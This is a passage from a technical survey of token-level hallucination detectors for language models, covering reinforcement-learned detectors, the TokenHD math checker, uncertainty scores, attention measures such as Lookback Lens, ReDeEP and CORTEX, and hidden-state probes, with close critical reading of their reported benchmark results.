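| Evidence alignment, 0.4B | 54.8 | 40.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training only | 59.5 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 59.3 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SOPO | 63.9 | 55.7 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 44.4 | 36.5 | 45.7 | 42.9 |

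Before reinforcement learning, the 4B model is no better overall than an encoder a tenth of its size. SOPO then puts it 4.4 points ahead, with the largest lead on summaries, although LettuceDetect-Large remains slightly better on questions. The extra accuracy requires a good deal of computation, since the model writes about 750 tokens for each answer it checks.

The hints' share of the gain is less certain. Dong and colleagues ran each trained model ten times on the test set, and SOPO led ordinary GRPO by 3.9 points on average, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.6. The interval covers chance variation in the test examples and the responses, but not in training, because they trained each model only once. With other base models, the lead was smaller, at 1.9 points for a 1.7B model and 0.4 for an 8B one. SOPO had the highest averages on four benchmarks outside RAGTruth, but on two of them the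 interval for its lead over CAPO, another reinforcement learning method, included zero.

GPT-5 may be better at finding errors than its low score suggests. It found 71.1% of the marked text, more than any trained detector in the table did overall, but its precision was only 30.7%. The trained detectors could learn from thousands of examples what RAGTruth's annotators mark and where those marks start and end, while GPT-5 had only a short prompt. Some of its extra marks are surely false alarms. Others may be real problems that the annotators let pass, or may include too much of the text around a real error.

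### Comparing scores across benchmarks

*ToolHACE* compares encoders and generative detectors on the same training and test data. It computes span F1 with the strict boundary rule, which requires an overlap (IoU) above 0.75.

| Detector | Training data | Span F1 | F1 for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Base | RAGTruth | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | RAGTruth | 44.2 | 60.3 |
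| ModernBERT-base | ToolHACE | 65.5 | 94.6 |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, generative | ToolHACE | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, generative | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | instructions only | 65.8 | 65.0 |

After training on ToolHACE, token classifiers and generative detectors judge whole answers about equally well, but generative detectors score more than 10 points higher at locating the error. The overlap rule probably explains part of this gap. If a token classifier leaves one word unflagged in the middle of a phrase, it produces two fragments, and both may fall short of the required overlap. A generative detector that quotes the phrase avoids this problem. A missed word hardly lowers the score under RAGTruth's character count, which may be why LettuceDetect looks more competitive there.

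The model card *lettucedect v2 taxonomy head* reports a similar difference on a task that also requires naming the type of error. LettuceDetect's encoder-based version has an F1 of 46.1, compared with 58.5 for a generative 2B model. Some of the encoder's errors come from naming the type, since it chooses the wrong category for 18% of spans even when given the correct boundaries.

LettuceDetect-Large scores 58.9 F1 on RAGTruth and 44.2 on ToolHACE, but the two results use different scoring rules, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure how much it lost by moving to new data. ModernBERT-large, which has the same architecture but was trained on ToolHACE, is a fairer comparison. It scores 64.7 on the same ToolHACE test, about 20 points higher, which shows how much the match between training and test data matters. However, language models and scripts inserted many of ToolHACE's errors, so part of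 that difference may come from learning to recognize the insertions.

Even with a single scoring rule, benchmark results may not carry over to practice, because precision depends on how much of the text is hallucinated. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth's test set, 5.4% of the text is hallucinated. LettuceDetect-Large's 67% precision and its recall on this part imply that it wrongly flags about 1.8% of the text that isn't hallucinated. If a better generator hallucinated only 1% of its text and both of the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 26%. Such a benchmark can rank detectors on one type of text under one set of labels, but its results can't be used to predict what share of alarms will be correct on text with a different hallucination rate.

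### Checking mathematics

Mathematical solutions usually come without a source document, but the problem and the earlier steps contain most of what a checker needs. Min and colleagues' detector, TokenHD, uses this context. It consists of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and an added layer that turns each token's final hidden state into a score. The detector doesn't write any reasoning before giving its scores, unlike the language models that helped label its training data.

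The labels are weighted averages of four critics' verdicts, so they can take any value from 0 to 1. Most tokens are sound, and a detector could achieve a low average error by giving everything a low score. Min and colleagues therefore weight the two parts of the training loss differently:

loss for token i = −[p · aᵢ · log sᵢ + n · (1 − aᵢ) · log(1 − sᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the token's label and sᵢ is the detector's score. The weight p is the share of tokens with labels at or below a cutoff, and n is the share above it. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, 10 labeled 1 and 190 labeled 0. Then p is 0.95 and n is 0.05, so each hallucinated token counts 19 times as much as a sound one, and the two groups have equal total weight (10 × 0.95 = 190 × 0.05 = 9.5). In Min and colleagues' tests, this weighting raised F1 on all four sets of math problems when they held false alarms roughly constant.

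The weighting also means that the scores aren't probabilities. For a token with label a, the score that minimizes the loss is pa / (pa + n(1 − a)). With the same weights, a token that the critics labeled 0.15 would ideally score 0.77, well above the threshold of 0.5. The formula also computes p and n separately for each solution, so in a solution without errors, n and all the labels are 0 and the loss is always 0. If the formula is taken literally, the detector would learn nothing from such solutions. But Min and colleagues added a small number of them to the training data, so their code may compute the weights differently.

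The TokenHD paper tests its detector on solutions by GPT-4o-mini and reports token F1 for solutions with errors. For correct solutions, the measure is the share of tokens the detector wrongly flags. The averages below cover Math-500, two years of the AIME competition and a set of olympiad problems.

| Model | F1, Math-500 | Wrongly flagged, Math-500 | Average F1, four sets | Average wrongly flagged, four sets |
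|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 5.2% | 63.6 | 8.1% |
| TokenHD-1.7B | 64.4 | 1.9% | 64.2 | 3.0% |
| TokenHD-4B | 64.6 | 1.9% | 65.6 | 4.0% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 1.3% | 66.4 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 0.2% | 53.6 | 0.3% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 0.1% | 71.4 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 0.3% | 85.9 | 0.2% |

Detection performance improves unevenly with model size, although Min and colleagues write that it "scales consistently". On Math-500, a thirteenfold increase in size, from 0.6B to 8B, adds less than one point of F1, and the 8B detector scores very slightly below the 4B one. The larger detector does raise fewer false alarms. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, the 0.6B detector would flag about 26 tokens and the 8B detector about 6. F1 rises more on the olympiad problems and the 2025 AIME, by 3.5 and 4.5 points, but on the 2025 AIME the 4B detector flags twice as much correct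 text as the 1.7B one. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small reversals may be due to chance.

Size may still matter more than it appears to in the Math-500 column. All the detectors use a threshold of 0.5, at which the smallest one flags much more text. If its threshold were raised to match the 8B detector's false alarms, it would probably catch fewer errors. Min and colleagues hold false alarms roughly equal when they compare training methods, but not when they compare sizes. They also mention that a 14B detector scores about two points higher on Math-500 than the 8B one.

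The comparison with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times the size of the smallest detector, has the same weakness. TokenHD-0.6B scores 8.6 points higher on F1 but flags over 20 times as much sound text in correct solutions as QwQ-32B does. The evidence for TokenHD-8B is stronger, since it leads by 9.5 points and has a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. GPT-5 supplied half of the reference labels, so its score of 86.7 isn't an independent measure of what is achievable.

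Min and colleagues also compare TokenHD with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. TokenHD-8B beats a 72B model of this kind by 30 to 57 points, but the gap is weak evidence of which is better at noticing mistakes, because the researchers got token scores by copying each step's score to all of its tokens. If 4 tokens in a 40-token step are wrong, a model that correctly rejects the step has a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18.

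### Facts without a source

The wording of a biography doesn't show whether Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949, because the date is well formed and fits the sentence. Without a source document, a text-only classifier can recognize the error only if its parameters store the right date or a fact that rules out the wrong one. These encoder classifiers are much smaller than the models whose text they check, so they probably store fewer such facts. Training on labeled biographies doesn't help much, because the classifier will have to check biographies of other people.

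Kobus and colleagues tested detectors on Mu-SHROOM in four languages, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia, which gives some idea of how much evidence helps. They used intersection over union (IoU) to measure the overlap between the spans the detectors flagged and those human annotators marked.

| Detector | Average IoU without passages | Average IoU with passages |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa with a linear layer | 0.39 | 0.49 |
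| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions and two examples | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to correct the answer | not tested | 0.54 |

Passages helped both XLM-RoBERTa and Gemini in every language. With them, Gemini placed first in the competition in Spanish, third in English and fifth in German. Without them, Gemini was barely ahead of XLM-RoBERTa on average and behind it in French (0.43 against 0.50), even though Gemini is far larger and presumably stores many more facts.

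When most answers contain an error, a classifier can do fairly well by marking the name or number that answers the question, whether or not it has any information about it. The encoder's IoU of 0.39 without any evidence therefore doesn't show that it had learned 39% of the facts. Kobus and colleagues say their methods still need testing on data with many more error-free answers. On English questions, XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.42 without passages, while a simple rule that flagged every word missing from the passages scored only 0.36, since it also flagged harmless paraphrases.

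Retrieval again reduces the problem to comparing two texts, but it works only if it finds the right text. Kobus and colleagues indexed only the English Wikipedia and translated questions in other languages into English. On a scale from 0 to 1, their retrieval score was 0.81 for English questions but 0.62 for French ones. A true detail missing from the retrieved passages looks just like an invented one, so the team let Gemini fall back on its own knowledge. A classifier given only the text also can't tell whether the generator assigned nearly all its probability to one date or spread it over dozens, because the output can be the same in both cases.

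## Signals from token probabilities and attention

The generator's next-token probabilities do distinguish these two cases, and a detector can use them without labeled training data. A wide spread over possible dates may mean that the model is guessing. Attention weights instead show how much the generator drew on a supplied document when it wrote a word.

### Measuring uncertainty

Obeso and colleagues compute *token entropy* from the probability p that the model assigns to every token v in its vocabulary, given the text so far:

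Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. *Token perplexity* uses only the token that the model actually wrote, tᵢ:

PPLᵢ = exp(−log p(tᵢ)) = 1 / p(tᵢ)

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. For both measures, Obeso and colleagues score each entity by the highest value among its tokens.

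Entropy and perplexity treat two wordings of the same fact as different outcomes. *Semantic entropy* is an attempt to fix this by grouping outcomes by meaning. It was designed for short questions, where the software can sample several complete answers and compare them. To apply it to one entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before the entity and have the model write ten new continuations, each up to twice the entity's length. GPT-4.1 compares the continuations in pairs and links two of them if each implies the other. Linked continuations form a group, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

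H = −Σ (n/10) · log(n/10), summed over the groups, where n is the number of continuations in a group

The score is 0 if all ten continuations mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings. An answer with 50 entities needs 500 continuations and 2,250 pairwise comparisons, and the software has to find where each entity starts.

### When uncertainty is misleading

Suppose a model has written "The 35th US president was" and assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "John", 0.3 to "Kennedy", 0.2 to "JFK" and 0.1 to "Jack". All four lead to the correct answer, but the token entropy is 1.28 nats. Semantic entropy handles this case well because ten sampled continuations would have the same meaning and form one group.

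Semantic entropy doesn't help when several different answers are correct. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a biography of the actress Taral Hicks says that she appeared "in films such as" *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. Any of the three could come first. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.09. The semantic entropy of ten continuations that split four, three and three is also 1.09.

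Suppose a model writing a biography has invented a doctoral supervisor called Robert and is about to name him again. It can copy the name from its own earlier text, so it might give "Robert" a probability of 0.97 and three alternatives 0.01 each.

| Next name (made-up probabilities) | Correct? | Entropy, first token | Perplexity, first token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | yes | 1.28 | 2.5 | 0 |
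| *A Bronx Tale* | yes | 1.09 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| Robert, the invented supervisor | no | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0 |

The invented name has the lowest entropy and perplexity in the table, and its semantic entropy is no higher than Kennedy's. These scores measure how many ways the model might continue. That is related to whether the model has stored the fact, but it also depends on the sentence.

Entropy detects hallucinations better on short questions, which usually have one right answer. On TriviaQA, its AUC is 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B. It falls to 0.74 on the long answers in LongFact and to 0.67 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with long answers. Semantic entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.72 and 0.65. Some of the gap may arise because Obeso and colleagues' TriviaQA test set lacks borderline questions. Even so, all three scores are weak on long answers, and linear probes clearly beat them there. Semantic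 entropy, which requires extra sampling, beats plain entropy only on math problems, where the software compares final answers. Its AUC there is 0.85, against 0.78 for plain entropy.

### Uncertainty scores on biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the HalluEntity paper, tested five uncertainty scores on the dataset's 157 biographies. It left out semantic entropy because the usual form of that measure does not score individual tokens. Each entity's score is the average of its token scores.

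*Likelihood* is the negative logarithm of the written token's probability, so it ranks tokens in the same order as perplexity. The second score is *entropy*. *Claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) takes the ten most likely alternatives at each position and uses a small language model to sort them by meaning. It then compares the probability of the alternatives that agree with the written token to the probability of those that either agree with or contradict it, ignoring the rest. *SAR* multiplies a token's likelihood score by its importance, measured by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning.

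*Focus*, the most elaborate of the five, scores only keywords, such as names, nouns and numbers, and gives every other token a zero. It first scores a keyword by its likelihood and entropy, adjusted for how rare the word is. It then adds 0.9 times an attention-weighted average of the scores of earlier tokens, so a word's score rises with the uncertainty of the words it depends on.

With Llama-3-8B supplying the probabilities, the results were:

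| Score | AUC | Average precision | Best F1 | Precision at best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

About 15% of the entities are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every entity would have a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26. At its best threshold, CCP flags every entity. Likelihood and entropy have F1 scores only 0.02 or 0.03 higher, even though Yeh and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the test data.

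Focus performs much better, but much of its lead may come from its keyword filter. The filter removes function words and commas, which HalluEntity nearly always labels as correct. Suppose a filter gave zero to half of the correct entities and to none of the hallucinated ones, and the remaining scores were random. The AUC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, close to Focus's 0.78, even though the detector could not tell a correct name or date from a wrong one. Yeh and colleagues find signs of this in Focus's errors. It misses few hallucinated names but also flags many correct ones, including "American" and *A Bronx Tale* in the biography of Taral Hicks. They conclude that its underlying uncertainty score separates true and false names poorly.

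Inherited uncertainty addresses a real problem, though. Hallucinations become more common toward the end of a sentence, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six, while the models become more confident. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood is high for the harmless opening "Fernandinho began" and low for the false detail "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Focus flags the false detail because that detail inherits uncertainty from "Ukrainian club" just before it. Correct words can inherit uncertainty too, which causes more false alarms late in the sentence.

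SAR has a different weakness, which is that it can score the words in a multiword name too low. In one biography that mentions the town of Santa Cruz, removing just "Santa" or just "Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of the sentence, so SAR treats each word as unimportant and lowers its score.

In Yeh and colleagues' tests of 17 open models, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Focus was the best score in every model family. Moving to a larger model in the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01. The exception was Focus with Gemma 2, where the 27B model had an AUC 0.12 higher than the 9B model.

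GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies and these 17 open models only scored them, so the scores measure the open models' uncertainty, not GPT-3.5's. Yeh and colleagues defend this by showing that different models give similar scores. When Llama-3-8B wrote the text, its token likelihoods had a correlation of 0.98 with those of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 with those of the much smaller phi-2. But most tokens are easy to predict, and agreement on those tokens can produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about rare names. An open model may also assign a correct date a low probability because it never learned the fact. GPT-3.5's own probabilities might therefore have worked better, although Obeso and colleagues also found modest AUCs when they used the generator's own probabilities.

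*Enoki* (2026) reports results for newer detectors on the same dataset. GPT-5.2, given only instructions, has an AUC of 0.78 and an average precision of 0.37, about the same as Focus. *Enoki*'s best system, which extracts facts from the answer and verifies them, has nearly the same AUC (0.80) but a much higher average precision (0.55). A detector can gain a lot of AUC by ranking names above commas, so average precision is probably the more useful measure here.

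### Attention to the source

If the model has a source document, a detector can check how much each word drew on it. Every layer of a language model runs several attention steps side by side, called *heads*, and each has its own weights. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed a simple feature based on these weights. For each head, they compute the average weight on a token of the supplied context and the average weight on a token of the answer so far. The *lookback ratio* is:

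lookback ratio = context average / (context average + answer average)

Suppose a document has 800 tokens, the answer so far has 100, and an attention head puts 60% of its attention on the document and the rest on the answer. The average attention per token is 0.6/800 = 0.00075 for the document and 0.4/100 = 0.004 for the answer. The ratio is therefore 0.00075/(0.00075 + 0.004), or about 0.16, even though most of the attention goes to the document. If the split stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 0.43 by the time the answer had 400 tokens. Because a low ratio alone doesn't indicate hallucination, a classifier has to learn which heads and values matter.

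Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span and train a linear classifier on the averages to tell supported spans from hallucinated ones. Unlike entropy, this requires labels, so they had the model write 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents, then used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated spans. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgments on 97% of 70 sampled summaries.

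Chuang and colleagues tested the classifier on spans that GPT-4o had already marked and on fixed windows of eight tokens. They counted a window as hallucinated if any part of it was hallucinated.

| Training task | Test task | AUC, marked spans | AUC, eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.85 |
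| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Testing on windows is closer to real use, because nobody marks the spans in advance, but the AUC of Lookback Lens on a new task then falls to 0.66. A classifier on the model's hidden states did better than Lookback Lens on windows from the task it was trained on (0.97 for questions) but worse on the new task (0.58). This is some evidence that the lookback ratios transfer better between tasks, though neither detector transfers well.

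The 0.87 score may be too high. A version for the 13B model, trained and tested on questions, scored 0.93 on marked spans but only 0.64 on windows. The difference may arise because the test for the 7B model put neighboring windows from the same answer in both the training and test halves, but it could also come from the model.

A more basic limit is that the attention that produces a token is computed at the position before it, as *LEMON* (2026) explains in its account of the lookback ratio. Chuang and colleagues point out that every candidate for the next token therefore shares the same attention pattern. In the RAGTruth answer about ultrasounds, the ratio just before the wrong "20" would have been the same if the model had picked the correct "24". The ratio could differ only at later steps, which is one reason to average over a span. It is also why Chuang and colleagues have the detector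 choose between chunks of several tokens when they use it to guide generation.

### Copied context and stored knowledge

A model can also attend to the right passage and still write something else. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) tries to distinguish between what a model takes from the document and what it adds from memory. It studies cases where the document is accurate and relevant.

To compute the *external context score* for an attention head, Sun and colleagues take the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight, average their final hidden states, and calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the current answer token. A high score means that the head attended to relevant text and that the content of this text is still present in the model's final state, whereas the lookback ratio measures only attention.

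The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much the feed-forward network, the other main part of each layer, changes the model's next-token prediction. This network processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores much of what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues use the model's own output step to convert the hidden states just before and just after the network into next-token probabilities. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more. The detector then combines both scores in a regression.

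In Llama-2-7B's answers from the RAGTruth training set, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score when the answer had no hallucinations. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination also tended to be "copying heads", which carry words from one part of the text to another (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46). The feed-forward networks in later layers changed the predictions more in hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues find that the model more often loses information from the document after attending to it than fails to attend to it. A detector based only on attention weights would miss many of the cases where the information is lost afterward.

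To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes made truthful answers less likely than the same changes to other parts of the model did. This shows that these parts matter for truthful answers, which is a little weaker than showing that they cause the hallucinations the model normally produces.

Sun and colleagues report that ReDeEP outperforms earlier detectors on the RAGTruth and Dolly datasets. The analysis of heads and layers is less informative about locating errors, because it averages scores over each whole answer before comparing answers with and without hallucinations. A 300-word answer with one wrong date counts as hallucinated, even though the other 299 words make up nearly all of its average.

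### Removing the documents

CORTEX, the detector from Furumai and colleagues, measures the influence of the documents more directly. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each answer token, the detector subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

Tokens supported by the documents should change in a consistent way, and hallucinated tokens should change less, or less consistently. The open model doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer, so CORTEX can check text from commercial models.

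The subtraction alone produces false alarms when an answer builds on itself. Suppose an answer correctly says that ultrasounds are best between 24 and 30 weeks, and then mentions "this six-week window". When the documents are removed, "24" and "30" are still there in the answer, so the hidden state for "six-week" may hardly change and the phrase looks unsupported. CORTEX therefore computes how much document influence the earlier answer tokens pass on, using the attention weights αᵢⱼ from token i to each earlier token j, and subtracts it:

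cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · Δhⱼ, summed over the earlier answer tokens

A small neural network, trained on labeled tokens, turns Δhᵢ and cᵢ into a score between 0 and 1. The method uses attention only to trace how one answer token influences another.

CORTEX's last step smooths the scores. It assumes a 0.993 probability that each token has the same label as the one before it, and computes the probability that each token is hallucinated given all the scores in the answer. Because this step uses scores from the whole answer, CORTEX is a post-hoc detector.

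Furumai and colleagues tested it on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on HalluRAG. In HalluRAG, GPT-4o labeled whole sentences, and every token takes its sentence's label. They adapted several older detectors to score tokens, including SAPLMA, which classifies ordinary hidden states, and RAGLens, which first breaks the model's internal states into sparse features. The table gives average precision as a range across three open models that read the answers.

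| Detector | RAGTruth, unsmoothed | RAGTruth, smoothed | HalluRAG, unsmoothed | HalluRAG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.39–0.42 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.71–0.75 |
| RAGLens | 0.42–0.46 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71–0.77 |
| CORTEX | 0.49–0.53 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.73–0.77 |

The paper's main results exaggerate CORTEX's lead by comparing its smoothed scores with unsmoothed scores from the other detectors. When all the detectors use the same smoothing, CORTEX still has the highest average precision on RAGTruth with all three models, but RAGLens is slightly ahead on HalluRAG with two of them.

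On RAGTruth with Qwen3-8B as the reader, the subtraction alone has an average precision of 0.47, barely above RAGLens's 0.46. Adding cᵢ raises it to 0.53, and smoothing then raises it to 0.59. Much of CORTEX's advantage over RAGLens therefore comes from tracing influence through earlier tokens.

Negative log-likelihood, the only uncertainty score in the comparison, did no better than guessing. Its average precision on RAGTruth was about 0.05, roughly the share of hallucinated text, and its AUC was 0.47. Unsupported additions are often ordinary advice that is easy to predict, which may explain why token probabilities don't distinguish them from supported text.

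The smoothing suits long spans better than short ones. Suppose the tokens of a wrong date score 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, and everything around them scores close to 0. Together these scores favor "hallucinated" by odds of 36 to 1. But marking only the date requires a label change at each end, and the smoothing makes those two changes about 20,000 times less likely than no change. The smoothed scores for the date all drop below 0.01. An isolated five-token error would need scores averaging about 0.88 to stay above 0.5. Someone using a fixed threshold would therefore miss many short errors, but average precision and AUC can hide this because they depend only on the ranking of the scores. Furumai and colleagues also note that smoothing can merge separate errors and the correct text between them into one long span. They use a milder setting, 0.93, to decide whether an answer contains any error.

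### When there is no source

Attention is useful for detecting ungrounded content because the source document is in the model's input, so a detector can measure whether the document influenced a word. This doesn't measure whether the word is correct. If the document gives the wrong founding year for Google, these detectors would likely flag the correct year if the model recalls it from memory, and miss the wrong year if the model copies it.

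A biography written from memory has no source document. The prompt asks for a biography of Lanny Flaherty and contains no birth date, so any birth date the model gives, correct or invented, must come from its parameters. A lookback ratio can still be computed because *LEMON* defines it over all the prompt's tokens, but attention to the words "Lanny Flaherty" shows only that the model was writing about him. ReDeEP's external context score has no document tokens to use. Its parametric knowledge score can still be computed, but here a correct answer also requires a large contribution from memory. CORTEX fails completely because, with no documents to remove, its two inputs are identical, Δhᵢ and cᵢ are zero for every token, and the classifier gives every token the same score. Furumai and colleagues say it isn't meant for claims that come only from a model's memory.

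Focus shows that attention can still be useful without a source, because it uses the weights to connect one answer token to another. It can pass uncertainty from "Ukrainian club" to "Shakhtar Donetsk", but it gets that uncertainty from token probabilities, not from attention. If the model assigned a high probability to every word of an invented career, Focus would have little uncertainty to pass on.

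## Probes on the model's own hidden states

When a model gives an invented name a probability of 0.97, its next-token probabilities provide no warning. Its hidden states contain thousands of other numbers, some of which may differ between invented and real names. Training a linear probe on labeled tokens is one way to test this.

A token's hidden state depends partly on the token itself, unlike the attention weights used to produce it. In the RAGTruth answer about ultrasounds, the hidden states at "20" and "24" would differ, so a probe can in principle score the two numbers differently.

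### Probes for ungrounded text

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-13B summarize news articles, reply in conversations using supplied sentences, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. In one conversation, the model wrote that four consecutive strikes in bowling are known as a "turkey", although the supplied sentence had three.

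Three annotators marked the smallest span that would have to change to make each answer grounded, such as the word "four". A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it. They agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained an error, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.39 and 0.55.

Each layer of the model updates a token's hidden state twice, first with the result of attention and then with the output of the feed-forward network. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so the researchers trained 80 linear probes, one for each update. They also trained *pooling probes*, which replace the current hidden state with a weighted average over the answer so far:

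h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · hⱼ, summed over the answer tokens up to and including token i

The weights αᵢⱼ sum to one and are proportional to exp(q · hⱼ), where q is a learned vector. The score for "strikes" can therefore depend on the hidden state at "four". A pooling probe can still run during generation, because the average never includes later tokens. Finally, an *ensemble* combines the scores of all 80 probes of one kind.

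CH-Wang and colleagues measured span-level F1 with partial credit for overlap. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe also marked, and precision is the average share of each probe-marked span that the annotators also marked. Both averages count long and short spans equally.

| Detector | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking at the best rate | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
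| Linear probe, best single layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Pooling probe, best single layer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Pooling probes, ensemble | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Expert annotator | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The probes clearly beat random marking on the summary and restaurant tasks. Their lead on the conversation task is small because random marking already scores 0.75 there. About 70% of the replies contain an error, and annotators were told to mark a whole reply if it was pure opinion, so random marking often picks text that the annotators also marked.

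The expert was a separate professional annotator who could study the training labels. The ensemble's lead over the expert on news summaries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert had to check each summary against a long article, and the reference labels were the majority votes of a team whose members often disagreed. A probe trained on thousands of answers labeled by that team can learn the team's labeling habits as well as the errors it found.

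Unsupported additions were easier for the probes to detect than contradictions, as they were for Yamada and Arase's text classifier.

### Planted errors and new tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues also trained probes on planted errors. For the conversations and restaurant descriptions, they changed the source so that an existing human-written answer no longer matched it. For the news summaries, they used an existing dataset in which people had edited the summaries rather than the source.

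They then tested whether these probes could tell if one of the model's own answers contained an error. For restaurant descriptions, the F1 was 0.90 after training on the model's natural errors but 0.71 after training on planted ones, the same as random guessing at the best rate. Training on planted errors also gave a lower F1 than training on natural ones in conversation (0.83 versus 0.94) and on news (0.66 versus 0.75), although the planted news dataset was also smaller. A probe trained on natural errors in news summaries scored only 0.17 on planted ones.

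One possible reason is that the planted examples contain a person's writing, while the natural ones contain the model's own, so its hidden states may reflect that difference as well as the error. For the news data, different annotation instructions may also have contributed.

Probes also transferred poorly between tasks. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on conversations scored 0.71, again no better than random guessing, and one trained on news scored 0.06. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks could help, or that there may be no consistent signal of hallucination.

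Probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, taken as those models read the 13B model's answers, did about as well as probes on the 13B model's own hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also concludes that detection doesn't require the generator's own hidden states, but it doesn't measure how much better those states would have done.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports much weaker results on grounded text. Linear probes on hidden states from four layers of Mistral-7B had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57 on that model's RAGTruth answers. A small recurrent network that processed the hidden states in sequence reached about 0.63. The paper's main method, which doesn't use the generator's hidden states, reached 0.77 to 0.83. Searching all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B for a better layer didn't close the gap.

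Other tests on RAGTruth have found a clearer signal. In Furumai and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained on ordinary hidden states did far better than guessing. Hidden states therefore probably contain information about which words are grounded, but how much of it a probe recovers seems to depend heavily on the model, the classifier and the training data.

### A probe for invented entities

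Obeso and colleagues train probes on answers written without a source document, so any useful signal has to come from what the model has stored about the subject and how it processes its own text. The probe reads the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). For the 8B model, the linear probe has only 4,097 trained parameters (4,096 weights and one constant).

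This is much deeper than layers 10 to 20 of 40, where CH-Wang and colleagues' probes generally performed best. The two studies used different models and examined different kinds of error, so neither result settles which layer is best. A LoRA probe's position also determines how much of the model can change, because the adapters go into all the layers before the probe.

The training set for the probes on the two Llama models contains about 25,000 answers. Each Llama model wrote 8,000 long answers, and three other models wrote 2,000 each. The remaining 3,000 are short answers to trivia questions. The probes therefore learn partly from hidden states that Llama computed while processing text written by other models. Training a LoRA probe for the 8B model on the full set takes less than two hours on one H100 GPU.

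### Training on spans instead of tokens

CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the signal of a hallucination might appear before the first wrong word, or only after the model has processed what it wrote, so its position may not match the words that annotators mark. Obeso and colleagues' labels have a related problem in phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the final digits may be wrong.

The usual loss for a probe is *binary cross-entropy*. For a token with score p, it is −log p if the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − p) otherwise, so a confident wrong score costs a lot. Obeso and colleagues combine a version computed over tokens with one computed over spans:

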